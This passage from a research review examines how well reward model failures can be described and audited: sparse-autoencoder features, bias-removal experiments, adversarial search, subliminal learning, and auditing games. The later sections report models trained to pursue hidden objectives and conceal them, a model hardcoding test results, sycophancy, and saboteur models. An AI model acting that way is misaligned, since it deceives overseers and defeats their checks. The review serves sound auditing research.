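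The invented preferences are the cleanest test, because three short rules describe the data completely: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The judge still disagreed with 13% of the labels. Since these preferences are easy to put into words, the method must have written imperfect rules, or the judge must have misapplied them. A stronger model would probably do better, but the result shows that poor reconstruction doesn't prove that a preference is indescribable.

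The result also depends on which model reads the list. Findeis and colleagues gave three models the same list, which GPT-4o had written for the reversed labels. GPT-4o agreed with 70.0% of the labels, Claude 3 Haiku with 59.7% and Claude 3 Opus with 58.9%. With only 65 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 6 points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the gap is real, some of the information lay in how GPT-4o interprets the wording, and anyone else reading the list in an audit report would miss it.

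Movva and colleagues compared their features with these principles on five datasets, using the top ten from each method. After controlling for length, they found that 43 of the 50 features significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. When they put both sets into one regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21, so each method found something the other missed. The principles tended to be broader and missed LMArena's preference for unsafe answers. But the comparison seems to use the features' numerical values, while a language model has to apply the principles. Some of the features' advantage may therefore come from skipping the two steps where names lose information.

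### Features inside a reward model

A sparse autoencoder can also take a reward model's own activations as input, which avoids the information loss from a general text embedding. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, did this early on with an open preference model. They looked for features that affected the score and used them to write a "jailbreak" answer by hand. One reader commented that the features looked very superficial, such as a penalty for web addresses. Another use for such features, raised in the discussion, is to check whether an edit made for a counterfactual pair has changed something else that affects the score. For example, someone who shortens an answer may accidentally remove its final punctuation.

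SARM, the model from *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, makes the features part of the calculation. It passes the activations from the middle of a language model through a pretrained autoencoder's encoder, then adds up the results:

r = Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ

Each z is a feature's value and each w is a learned weight. The score is exactly this sum, so the features and their weights fully determine it. The developers also changed the weight of one safety feature, which they chose using a scoring method from *SAFER* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025). This raised the scores of safe answers to safety prompts and barely changed the scores of other answers.

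The feature names are the weak point of these explanations. In the version built on a 3-billion-parameter language model, 144 features are active for each answer, so a full explanation of one score would contain up to 144 names. GPT-4o wrote the names after seeing texts that activated each feature, but the developers didn't test whether the names predict activation on new texts. GPT-4o's explanation of one feature covers technology, science and general advice, which could apply to a large share of answers. The developers acknowledge that some features have no clear meaning.

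Good performance isn't evidence that the features are meaningful either. The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, but a version with a randomly initialised layer in place of the encoder scored 68.4. Training also adjusts the language model's layers below the encoder, so they may learn to supply useful information to almost any encoder.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) make a sharper version of this comparison. They find the autoencoder features that are active much more often for better answers than for worse ones, or the reverse, and keep the top 128 of each kind. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the language model's activations. They measure how far an answer's activations extend along each of these 256 directions and train a small network to turn the measurements into a score. The table shows the small network's accuracy on three datasets when given different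 inputs.

| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Values of the sparse features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

Using the selected directions instead of the full activations loses almost no accuracy. But random directions come within 3 points, and the sparse values do no better than random directions overall. A set of directions can therefore preserve nearly all the information about preferences even if no single direction has a clear meaning.

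Liu and colleagues explain only four of the ten leading TruthfulQA features, including "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". These explanations make sense for a model that separates true answers from false ones, but nobody could use them to choose the true answer 93.6% of the time without already knowing the facts.

None of these studies follows a single dataset from the text to a reader's judgements. Movva and colleagues measure the first two losses by AUC and the third by correlation, while Findeis and colleagues measure agreement after the names have been written and read, so the results can't be added up. The missing experiment is to have a language model apply all the names to each pair, predict people's choices from its verdicts alone, and report the AUC next to the others. This would take fairly little compute. Movva and colleagues came close when they had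 GPT-5 mini apply twelve names to 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets, but they used the verdicts to compare preferences across datasets and didn't report how well the verdicts predicted choices.

### Noise, taste and missing patterns

Even the reward models in the comparison fail to predict many of people's choices. Some of these errors are due to noise, since the same person may choose differently on another day. Others come from stable differences between people, or from regular patterns that the models haven't learned.

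Differences in taste are easiest to see in Community Alignment, which records who made each choice. Movva and colleagues estimated a separate coefficient for each annotator's preference for prose over lists. The average was −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across annotators, and they estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose. A model that learns only the average will get many of these people's choices wrong, even though "likes prose" describes their taste accurately. Using up to 16 of a person's conversations to learn their preference about prose improved prediction of their other choices by at most 1.1%, so this difference explains little of what the average misses.

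Findeis and colleagues found a similar division in PRISM. They took 30 choices by people from one region who had favoured the model Mistral-7b. Principles derived from those choices reproduced 77.2% of them, while principles from a second group, who had rejected Llama-2-7b, reproduced 50.0%. The first group's principles favoured concise answers, while the second group's often favoured more detail. The researchers tested each group's principles on the same choices they had used to write them, so the 77.2% is probably too high.

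Separating the parts of the remainder would require several people to judge the same pairs, and each person to judge some pairs again later. Suppose people repeat their earlier choice 85% of the time. If every pair is equally difficult and a person makes their usual choice with probability p, then

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.85

which gives p ≈ 0.92. A predictor that knew everyone's usual choices would be right 92% of the time. The other figures in this table are also invented.

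| Predictor | Correct | Reason for the drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's usual choice | 92% | Noise (8 points below perfect prediction) |
| The majority's choice | 78% | Individual taste |
| A reward model | 72% | Patterns that the reward model missed |
| A reader with only the names | 66% | Patterns missing from the names, or misread |

AlpacaEval has four annotators for each pair, which is enough to measure disagreement between people but not to separate taste from noise. The last two rows matter for HH-RLHF, where the reward model predicts unseen choices much better than the features do, so the gap must contain real patterns. Those patterns may still have ordinary names. "Answers the question correctly" is a short description, for example, but an embedding of the answers alone can easily miss it. To find out whether a pattern is hard to describe, researchers would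 have to collect the pairs that the reward model predicts and the named features don't, have people or language models propose new names, and test those names on fresh pairs.

### People's choices and a reward model's errors

The percentages for Movva and colleagues' features all concern people's choices, but an audit of a reward model is about its errors. A feature can explain many choices without explaining any errors. If people prefer lists and the reward model scores lists higher to exactly the same degree, the feature will be prominent in the regression even though there is no error to fix. The signal that the features fail to recover consists of the reward model's correct predictions rather than its errors, so the missing 70% on HH-RLHF shows how little the features explain of what the reward model gets right.

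Researchers could use the same features to study errors by fitting the regression twice to the same pairs, once to people's choices and once to the reward model's. A feature with a coefficient of 0.4 for people and 0.9 for the reward model would be a likely bias. If the reward model's coefficient were zero instead, that would suggest the model ignores something people value. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) comes closer to studying errors. It uses sparse autoencoders to look for features behind contradictory preferences, where a reward model changes its choice after a paraphrase or another edit that preserves the meaning.

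Two regressions would still miss any attribute that hardly varies in the data. Movva and colleagues' autoencoder learns only how the answers in a dataset differ. If no answer has triple spaces between its words, no feature will represent them, and neither regression will show a reward model's preference for them.

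## Reward model failures that resist a short description

A list of named attributes can miss a failure even if it includes every relevant attribute and each one varies widely in the data. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 preference pairs and records whether the prompt contains code and whether the better answer contains a list. Each attribute is present in half the pairs, independently of the other. The reward model gets 40% of pairs wrong when exactly one of the attributes is present and 10% wrong otherwise.

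| Error rate | Better answer has a list | Better answer has no list | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt contains code | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Prompt contains no code | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| All | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The error rate is 25% overall, and also 25% for prompts with code, prompts without code, answers with lists and answers without lists. Yet 200 of the 250 errors are in the 500 pairs that have either code in the prompt or a list in the answer, but not both. An auditor who tests one phrase at a time will find nothing, even with more data. Barlow would discard both attributes, and a regression with one coefficient per attribute would set both coefficients to zero.

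A table search that tries two conditions at once would find the failure. With 20 columns of five values each, it would check 4,750 combinations. But if the rule involved three such attributes, and the error rate were 40% whenever an odd number of them were present, every combination of two would also have a 25% error rate.

Exact cancellation like this is unusual because it requires each attribute to be present in half the pairs. If each were present in 30%, pairs with code would have an error rate of 31%, compared with 22.6% overall. The auditor would probably report a mild problem with code based on this 8-point gap, although the gap for the real failure is 17 points.

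The length of the description also depends on the available words. If the attributes were "the prompt is formal" and "the better answer is formal", the same rule would be "the better answer's tone doesn't match the prompt". There is no similar shorthand for code and lists, so their rule takes a whole sentence.

### Why a phrase can fail

A rule with several conditions is only one of the obstacles to a short description.

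| Obstacle | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The rule has several conditions | Errors when exactly one of two attributes is present | A longer description |
| No word exists for the property | The writing style of one language model | A formula, examples or a new word |
| Many small failures add up | Slightly worse accuracy on dozens of unrelated topics | More data and a long list |
| The accepted phrase is wrong | "Prefers long answers", for a model that penalises wordiness | A test of the phrase on new pairs |

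More than one of these obstacles can apply to the same failure. For example, describing the prompts on which the Skywork model rewards triple spacing may require several conditions, and nobody yet knows which ones.

A reward model may have many small failures that add up, each easy to name but too small to detect. Suppose a reward model is right on 75% of pairs on each of 40 unrelated topics and 85% of pairs on everything else. Each topic makes up 0.5% of the data, so a test set of 10,000 pairs contains 50 pairs per topic. Even if the auditor tested exactly these 40 topics, only about four would be significant after a Bonferroni correction. Together the topics cover a fifth of the data and lower overall accuracy by 2 points.

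People can keep using a wrong description of a failure because it used to be correct. Fein and colleagues used school maths problems to test whether five reward models prefer long answers. They paired incorrect answers with correct ones of similar length, then had a language model lengthen the correct answers from an average of 171 words to 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer higher.

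| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, fits the familiar description of a reward model that prefers longer answers. The other four do worse when the correct answer is long, perhaps because their developers chose training data to prevent that preference and overcorrected. Some of the longer versions may also contain new mistakes, which would justify a lower score.

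On RewardBench 2, all five models tended to give longer answers higher scores, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.61. Those correlations mix answers to different prompts, so they may partly reflect which prompts call for long answers. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlations on one set of everyday requests ranged from −0.06 to 0.17. "Prefers long answers" and "penalises long answers" can therefore both seem true of the same reward model, so an accurate description has to specify which answers are being compared.

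### Easy to measure, hard to name

The writing style of a language model is the best candidate for a property without a word. The measure from Fein and colleagues mentioned earlier compares an answer's probability under one language model with its probability under others. For language model m and an answer y to a prompt x, the formula is

s(m) = log P(y | x, under model m) / bytes in y

Δs(m) = s(m) − median of s over the other models

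The subtraction removes what all the models have in common. A plain sentence such as "Paris is the capital of France" is probable under every model, so its Δs is close to zero. If an answer has an s of −0.50 under one model and a median s of −0.60 under the others, its Δs is 0.10, so the answer is more typical of that model than of the rest.

Fein and colleagues calculated Δs for ten open language models on 4,800 answers and correlated it with each reward model's scores. The table shows four of the ten.

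| Language model | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.27 | +0.25 | +0.24 | +0.37 | +0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.11 | +0.19 | +0.17 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Llama-2-7B | +0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | +0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.12 | +0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| Average size, all ten | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

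A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in the scores' ranking, and the largest correlation in the table, 0.37, corresponds to roughly 14%. Style therefore mostly has a small, diffuse influence on the scores.

These correlations do not prove that the reward models make errors. All five favour text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, and such text may be better on average. Quality is a less convincing explanation of the Gemma-2-9B results, because that model's style correlates with lower scores from AllenAI-Llama-8B but slightly higher scores from Skywork-Llama-8B. The calculation also pools scores across prompts, although scores from different prompts are not comparable.

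"Sounds like Qwen2.5-7B" is a short description that a program with access to the ten language models can apply precisely, but a person who has never read that model's output can't apply it. Ordinary words would probably describe the styles poorly, though this is a guess, because Fein and colleagues did not ask people or language models to describe them.

### Easy to name, hard to remove

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. To test for it, Fein and colleagues added suggestions such as "I think the answer is …" to questions with several possible answers. They kept only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, so agreeing with a wrong suggestion was clearly an error.

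Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured the user's wrong answer on 24% of these questions, Skywork-Llama-8B on 31%, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on 43%, AllenAI-Llama-8B on 58% and DeBERTa on 63%. "Favours the user's answer even when it is wrong" is a short description that anyone can apply to new pairs, but it omits that the rate can vary with the type of question. Skywork-Llama-8B favoured the user's wrong answer on 51% of school maths questions but only 12% of a set of factual questions.

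Fein and colleagues then tried to remove this bias and several others from the reward models' activations. They averaged the activations for answers with the bias, subtracted the average for answers without it, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction p. They then removed the part of each activation h that lies along p:

new h = h − (p · h) p

If an activation had only two numbers, (3, 4), and p were (1, 0), the new activation would be (0, 4). The reward model computes its score from the new activation, so it cannot use anything encoded only along p.

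This worked well for hedging. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy dropped by 22.6 points on average. After the removal, the change ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

Removing a single direction from the activations did not work for sycophancy. On one collection of tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but on questions that it would otherwise have got wrong, its agreement with correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On school maths, AllenAI-Llama-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. The activations apparently represent harmful and helpful agreement in much the same way, so removing a single direction affects both.

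That problem comes from how the network represents agreement, not from how hard sycophancy is to describe. The difficulty of removing a bias is therefore not evidence that it is hard to describe. Computing p requires two sets of examples but no description, so a developer could remove a bias that nobody has named.

Fein and colleagues classify style, like sycophancy, as a complex bias that a simple correction can't fix, because style depends on the prompt and mixes with content. Their separability test only weakly supports this. A linear classifier could partly detect style in the activations, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.85, and removing one direction reduced this to between 0.53 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. For length, which they classify as simple, the AUC after removal was 0.51 to 0.77.

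### Searching without a description

An auditor can also look for failures without starting from any attribute. REFORM, the method from *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, uses the reward model to guide the search. To make a good answer with a low score, it uses a language model trained to write good answers. At each step, this model proposes several likely next words, the reward model scores the answer so far with each word added, and REFORM picks a word that keeps the score low and the text fluent. To make a bad answer with a high score, it uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and favours high scores instead.

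The search succeeds if the new good answer scores below the worse answer in the original pair, or the new bad answer scores above the better one. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 checked whether the new answers were still good or bad as intended.

Pathmanathan and Huang compared their method, REFORM, with random edits and with the attribute-based edits of Jiang and colleagues. All three could find bad answers with high scores, but REFORM was much better at finding good answers with low scores. This suggests that a fixed list of attributes misses failures that depend on the particular reward model. However, Pathmanathan and Huang sampled only once per test example to save money, so more attempts might have helped the other methods.

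*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* also uses the failures to repair the reward model. The method runs the search on the 5% of training pairs that the model ranked most confidently, adds the failures to the training data with the correct labels, and trains a new model. The new model performed better, on average, when a language model padded the answers or repeated or misspelled harmful words. The version published at a 2026 conference reports an average robustness improvement of 35% to 45%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, which is within sampling error for 512 pairs.

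So a developer can find failures and partly repair them without describing them, but this doesn't mean the failures resist description. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that their method finds examples of failures but not the reasons for them, which would require a further analysis of attributes. Some of the failures may have ordinary names, since training on them helped with misspellings and padding. The original reward models also ranked about a third of ordinary pairs wrongly, so there were many failures to find, and a stronger reward model would be a harder test of the method.

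### Every one-word answer

A search can cover every possible answer when the answers are very short. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words, word fragments and symbols that a language model reads and writes. The models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma have about 256,000.

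This search covered every one-token answer to the prompt, and no attribute guided it. Christian and colleagues then looked for patterns in the rankings and found several with ordinary names. For example, more common words tended to score higher. After controlling for how positive or negative the words were, this effect was significant in five of the ten models for the "greatest" prompt and in eight for a prompt about the "worst" thing ever.

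Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models with people, using a website that ranks about 7,500 things, people and concepts by having visitors choose between pairs. "Black people" ranked around 203rd with the visitors but 6,591st on average with the reward models. The visitors are not a representative sample, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily. They suggest that training against harmful content may have taught the models to avoid any mention of certain groups.

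Other differences between the models are harder to summarise. On average, two reward models put about 78% of pairs of the website's items in the same order (a Kendall's τ rank correlation of 0.55). Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first and another ranked "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first. A description like "overrates common words" doesn't explain any of these choices.

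Part of the difference comes from the base language model. A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), reports systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on different base models, controlling for the source and amount of preference data. "Built on Gemma" briefly describes the cause, but an auditor can't tell from it which answers the reward model will overrate.

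A complete search isn't practical for longer answers, since even two Gemma tokens make more than 65 billion combinations. Christian and colleagues therefore used an algorithm that starts with a string of tokens and repeatedly replaces some of them to raise or lower the score. The highest-scoring strings often contained emojis and were often ungrammatical. These may be the hardest outputs to describe, but ordinary language models rarely write such strings, so they are weak evidence about failures in normal use.

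### Patterns that people don't see

Research on subliminal learning provides stronger evidence that models can use patterns that people cannot see. In the original experiment, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers (described in Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*). They then trained a second copy of the model on data containing only these numbers and separators, and it became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

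The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, which leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually when they used a different system prompt from the one in training. With the same prompt, one model mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers about its favourite animal. Without a system prompt, that fell to about 13%, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

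The pattern can also be specific to one model. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed a model's stated favourite animal using lists of truly random numbers, which no cat-loving model had generated, and leaving selected numbers out of the training objective. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model, so a list of them from one run would not apply to the next.

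Two studies are closer to reward models because they use preference pairs. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral model wrote the lists of numbers, and a judge model with a favourite animal only chose between them. Training the neutral model on these choices shifted its preferences towards the judge's animal, clearly for cats and lions but only weakly for pandas. Training it on the reversed choices shifted its preferences away from that animal.

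The other study used real preference data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, started with about 740,000 pairs from an existing dataset and selected 25,000 using a method from Aden-Ali and colleagues. Each pair gets a weight

w = [log P(better | instruction) − log P(worse | instruction)] − [log P(better) − log P(worse)]

Here P is the probability that a language model assigns to each answer, with or without an instruction such as "You are extremely sycophantic". A high w means the instruction shifts the language model towards the answer the annotators chose. According to Aden-Ali and colleagues, pairs selected this way appear unrelated to the instruction, yet training on them produces the behaviour it describes. Hu and colleagues found that this worked for sycophancy, and also when the model they trained was unrelated to the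 one used to select the pairs. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) applies the same kind of selection to four other preference datasets, including HH-RLHF.

The weight w resembles Fein and colleagues' measure of style, since both compare how probable a text is under two conditions. Such patterns exist in preference data, and a reward model trained on the same pairs could learn them. But all these experiments trained language models that write answers, and none tested a reward model. Most of the datasets were also built to contain a hidden pattern, so the experiments don't show how often one arises by accident.

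Image classifiers provided an earlier example. An attacker can change a classifier's answer by altering an image too slightly for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute this to "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the right label but that a tiny change can destroy. They call these features incomprehensible to humans. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) recounts how Ilyas and colleagues showed that a classifier could do well after training on images in which only such features were useful.

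Later work complicates this account. In an experiment described in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), people saw adversarial images and had to choose the label a computer would give. They did much better than chance on most of them, so the images were not completely meaningless to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are tied to patterns people recognise, and may be easier to interpret than they seem. According to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), other adversarial images exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than predictive features.

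The image research applies only loosely to reward models. An attacker can change every pixel in an image by an invisible amount, but words are discrete and can't be changed that gradually. Text does allow small edits that most readers would ignore, such as extra spaces, but people can see and describe them once someone points them out. The image research still shows that a pattern can be useful for prediction without being obvious to people, so similar patterns in reward models are plausible.

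### Better describers

A better describer may be able to put into words a failure that people can't describe today. The best evidence for this comes from Hu and colleagues, who developed SALVE, a method that tries to describe a hidden pattern in a dataset in a sentence.

SALVE first learns a "soft prompt", a sequence of 128 embeddings that replaces a written instruction and maximizes the probability of the training data, while the model's weights stay fixed. SALVE then prompts the same model to state its instructions in words. The answers are unreliable, so SALVE builds the description one sentence at a time. In each round, it samples possible next sentences, tests how well the model predicts the training data with each resulting description as its instruction, and keeps the best four.

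Hu and colleagues tried this on lists of numbers from models with a favourite animal. SALVE named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, and LARGO, an earlier method that also puts a soft prompt into words, named it in 17. Seven other methods never named it. In one of those, GPT-5.4-mini proposed instructions based on examples, and these included descriptions like "strict numeric puzzle solver". An auditor who had tried only that method might have concluded that the pattern couldn't be described in words.

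The successful descriptions were still incomplete. The average loss on new data was 0.523 with no instruction, 0.437 with SALVE's descriptions and 0.410 with the original instruction, so SALVE's descriptions gave about three quarters of the improvement that the original instruction did.

SALVE also worked on the selected preference pairs. For nearly every model tested, at least one of three runs produced a description from which a language model could usually guess the hidden trait. On randomly chosen pairs, the guesses almost always failed. This is encouraging for audits of preference data, because the selected pairs seemed unrelated to the trait. But an auditor who knows that the pairs encourage sycophancy still doesn't know which property of the answers is responsible.

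These datasets also suit SALVE unusually well because written instructions shaped nearly all of them, giving SALVE a sentence to recover. A reward model's failure may come from thousands of annotators' choices and the tendencies of its base model, with no written instruction to recover. SALVE's descriptions can also contain invented details, such as a warning in one sycophancy description about being "very judgmental about carbs".

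Researchers could test whether a failure resists description by measuring how well the best available description predicts errors on new pairs as the length limit is raised. In the example with code and lists, either attribute alone predicts nothing, but a sentence about both separates pairs with a 40% error rate from pairs with a 10% error rate. For a failure spread over 40 topics, predictions would improve slowly as the description listed more of them. If long descriptions from several strong describers still predicted errors much less well than a program with access to the reward model's activations, that would be good evidence that the failure resists description. None of these studies includes this measurement for a reward model.

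Hu and colleagues point out that a single instruction may capture only a dataset's most prominent effects. They suggest dividing the data into parts and finding a separate description for each, which would again require finding the right slices.

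## How far audits that rely on language can be trusted

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game. Experimenters trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit the biases of reward models. Teams of researchers who didn't know the objective had to find it and put it into words.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the experimenters built the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on texts that included documents about an invented academic paper. This paper, attributed to Oxford, lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

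Three of the four teams found the objective. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success at the game depended crucially on access to the model's training data. Some interpretability tools were also useful, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that they worked by helping auditors trace the model's odd behaviour back to that data.

AI agents have since played the same game. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent with chat, interpretability and data search tools succeeded 13% of the time and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents may succeed less often on other models.

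### Why the game is a favourable case

The hidden objective fits in one sentence, and documents in the training data explain it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let agents search only the first collection of texts, the agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Sparse autoencoders seem to have benefited from the same documents, since agents had succeeded with an autoencoder trained on them but failed with one trained on other text.

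A real reward model learns from people's choices, and usually no document describes the biases it acquires. An auditor can search the preference data for pairs where people chose the longer answer, but only after thinking of length as a possible bias.

Winning also requires less than an audit would. An agent wins by discovering that the model knowingly exploits reward model biases, which it can do after seeing only a few of the 47. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that auditors would find nearly all of them.

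Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the game harder by withholding the training data. Agents with a tool that turns the model's activations into paragraphs of text won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without it. The tool mainly helped agents connect a bias they had already noticed, such as adding chocolate to recipes, to the general idea of reward model bias. It did not significantly increase the number of individual biases they found.

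### Fourteen planted behaviours

A single auditing game shows little about which methods work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours are obvious, such as flattering every user, and others appear only in certain contexts, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

Some models learned their planted behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it, and others from 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with ordinary conversations. All the models were then trained not to confess to the behaviour. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if a language model judged that any of the ten guesses described the planted behaviour.

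| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with help from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing tool, Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

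The best tool did especially well on models trained on documents, succeeding 82.6% or 86.6% of the time depending on how strongly the models were also trained not to confess. These models learned to predict text that describes their own behaviour, so they may produce similar text when they continue a document. On models trained on demonstrations and more strongly trained not to confess, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

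Reward models are probably closer to this harder case, because they also learn from examples. But even the demonstrations were easier than natural data in one respect, because Sheshadri and colleagues produced them by giving another model a written description of the behaviour. Each of the 56 models therefore has a correct answer that can be stated in a sentence. They also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

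Some agents had the evidence but misdescribed the behavior. One model became drastically more peppy as conversations went on. The Petri summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents reported sycophancy. Another model cheated on programming tests by hardcoding the expected results. A sparse autoencoder returned features about competitive programming problems. The agents asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Agents can therefore choose a familiar label over a more accurate description, even when the accurate one is short.

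The scoring doesn't penalise wrong guesses. An agent with one correct guess and nine false ones gets full credit, but a developer who received those ten findings would have to investigate them all. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include benign models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. That is encouraging, but there were only five models, and the saboteurs weren't trained to conceal what they did.

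### Explanations of single neurons

In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a small language model. A neuron is a single unit of a network, and the explanation "days of the week" means that the neuron activates on text about those days. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of GPT-4's most confident explanations.

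They measured two things:

precision = texts that fit the explanation and activate the neuron / all texts that fit the explanation

recall = texts that fit the explanation and activate the neuron / all texts that activate the neuron

Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. For a failure slice, precision corresponds to the failure rate among cases that fit a description, and recall corresponds to the share of all failures that the description covers.

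GPT-4's confidence scores had missed these errors because each score was based on only five examples that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If 1% of texts contain "2001", the five random examples will include a text with "2001" only about 5% of the time, so the explanation will usually get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong. An auditor who checks a description against only a slice's worst errors and a few random pairs could miss mistakes in the description for the same reason.

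Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output. The model should continue "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a group of neurons represents the year, replacing their activations with those from a sentence about 2000 should change the continuation to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had no more effect than random ones. Neurons chosen by measuring their activations on relevant words had a much larger effect, so the activations contained useful information that the explanations had lost.

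Part of the problem was vague wording. More than 30% of the explanations in the dataset contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a programming language instead, to make them more precise. The patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava tested on RewardBench 2 were short programs. Anyone can run such a program and get the same result, but it is harder to write one that recognises condescension than one that counts bullet points.

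These results are old, and both the explainer and the network are weak by current standards.

### Readouts that may only repeat the input

Newer methods feed one model's activations to a language model, which describes them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about activations. In one demonstration, the suspect model had been trained to get users to guess a secret word, "tree", without saying it. The oracle's answers revealed both the word and the goal.

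This would be valuable for reward models, which output only a score. But a description of an activation may contain only information that the auditor could have learned from the input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. It compared two readout methods against the same language model given only the original text.

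| Source of the answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readout (LIT) | 64% | 61% |
| Untrained readout (Patchscopes) | 38% | 27% |
| No activations, only the text | 64% | 68% |

The activations gave no overall advantage. Li and colleagues also trained a network to reconstruct the text from the activations and answered the questions from the reconstruction. Using activations from every word, this method matched the trained readout on about half the tasks. A readout could therefore do well on such questions by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge.

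The next test used facts that only the model under study had learned. The researchers trained that model on biographies of invented people, then asked the readout about those people. When the attributes matched stereotypes associated with the names, the trained readout identified the country of origin 72% of the time. When the attributes were shuffled, its accuracy fell to 3%. With invented names and invented attributes, both methods scored zero on every question, although the model under study had learned the facts.

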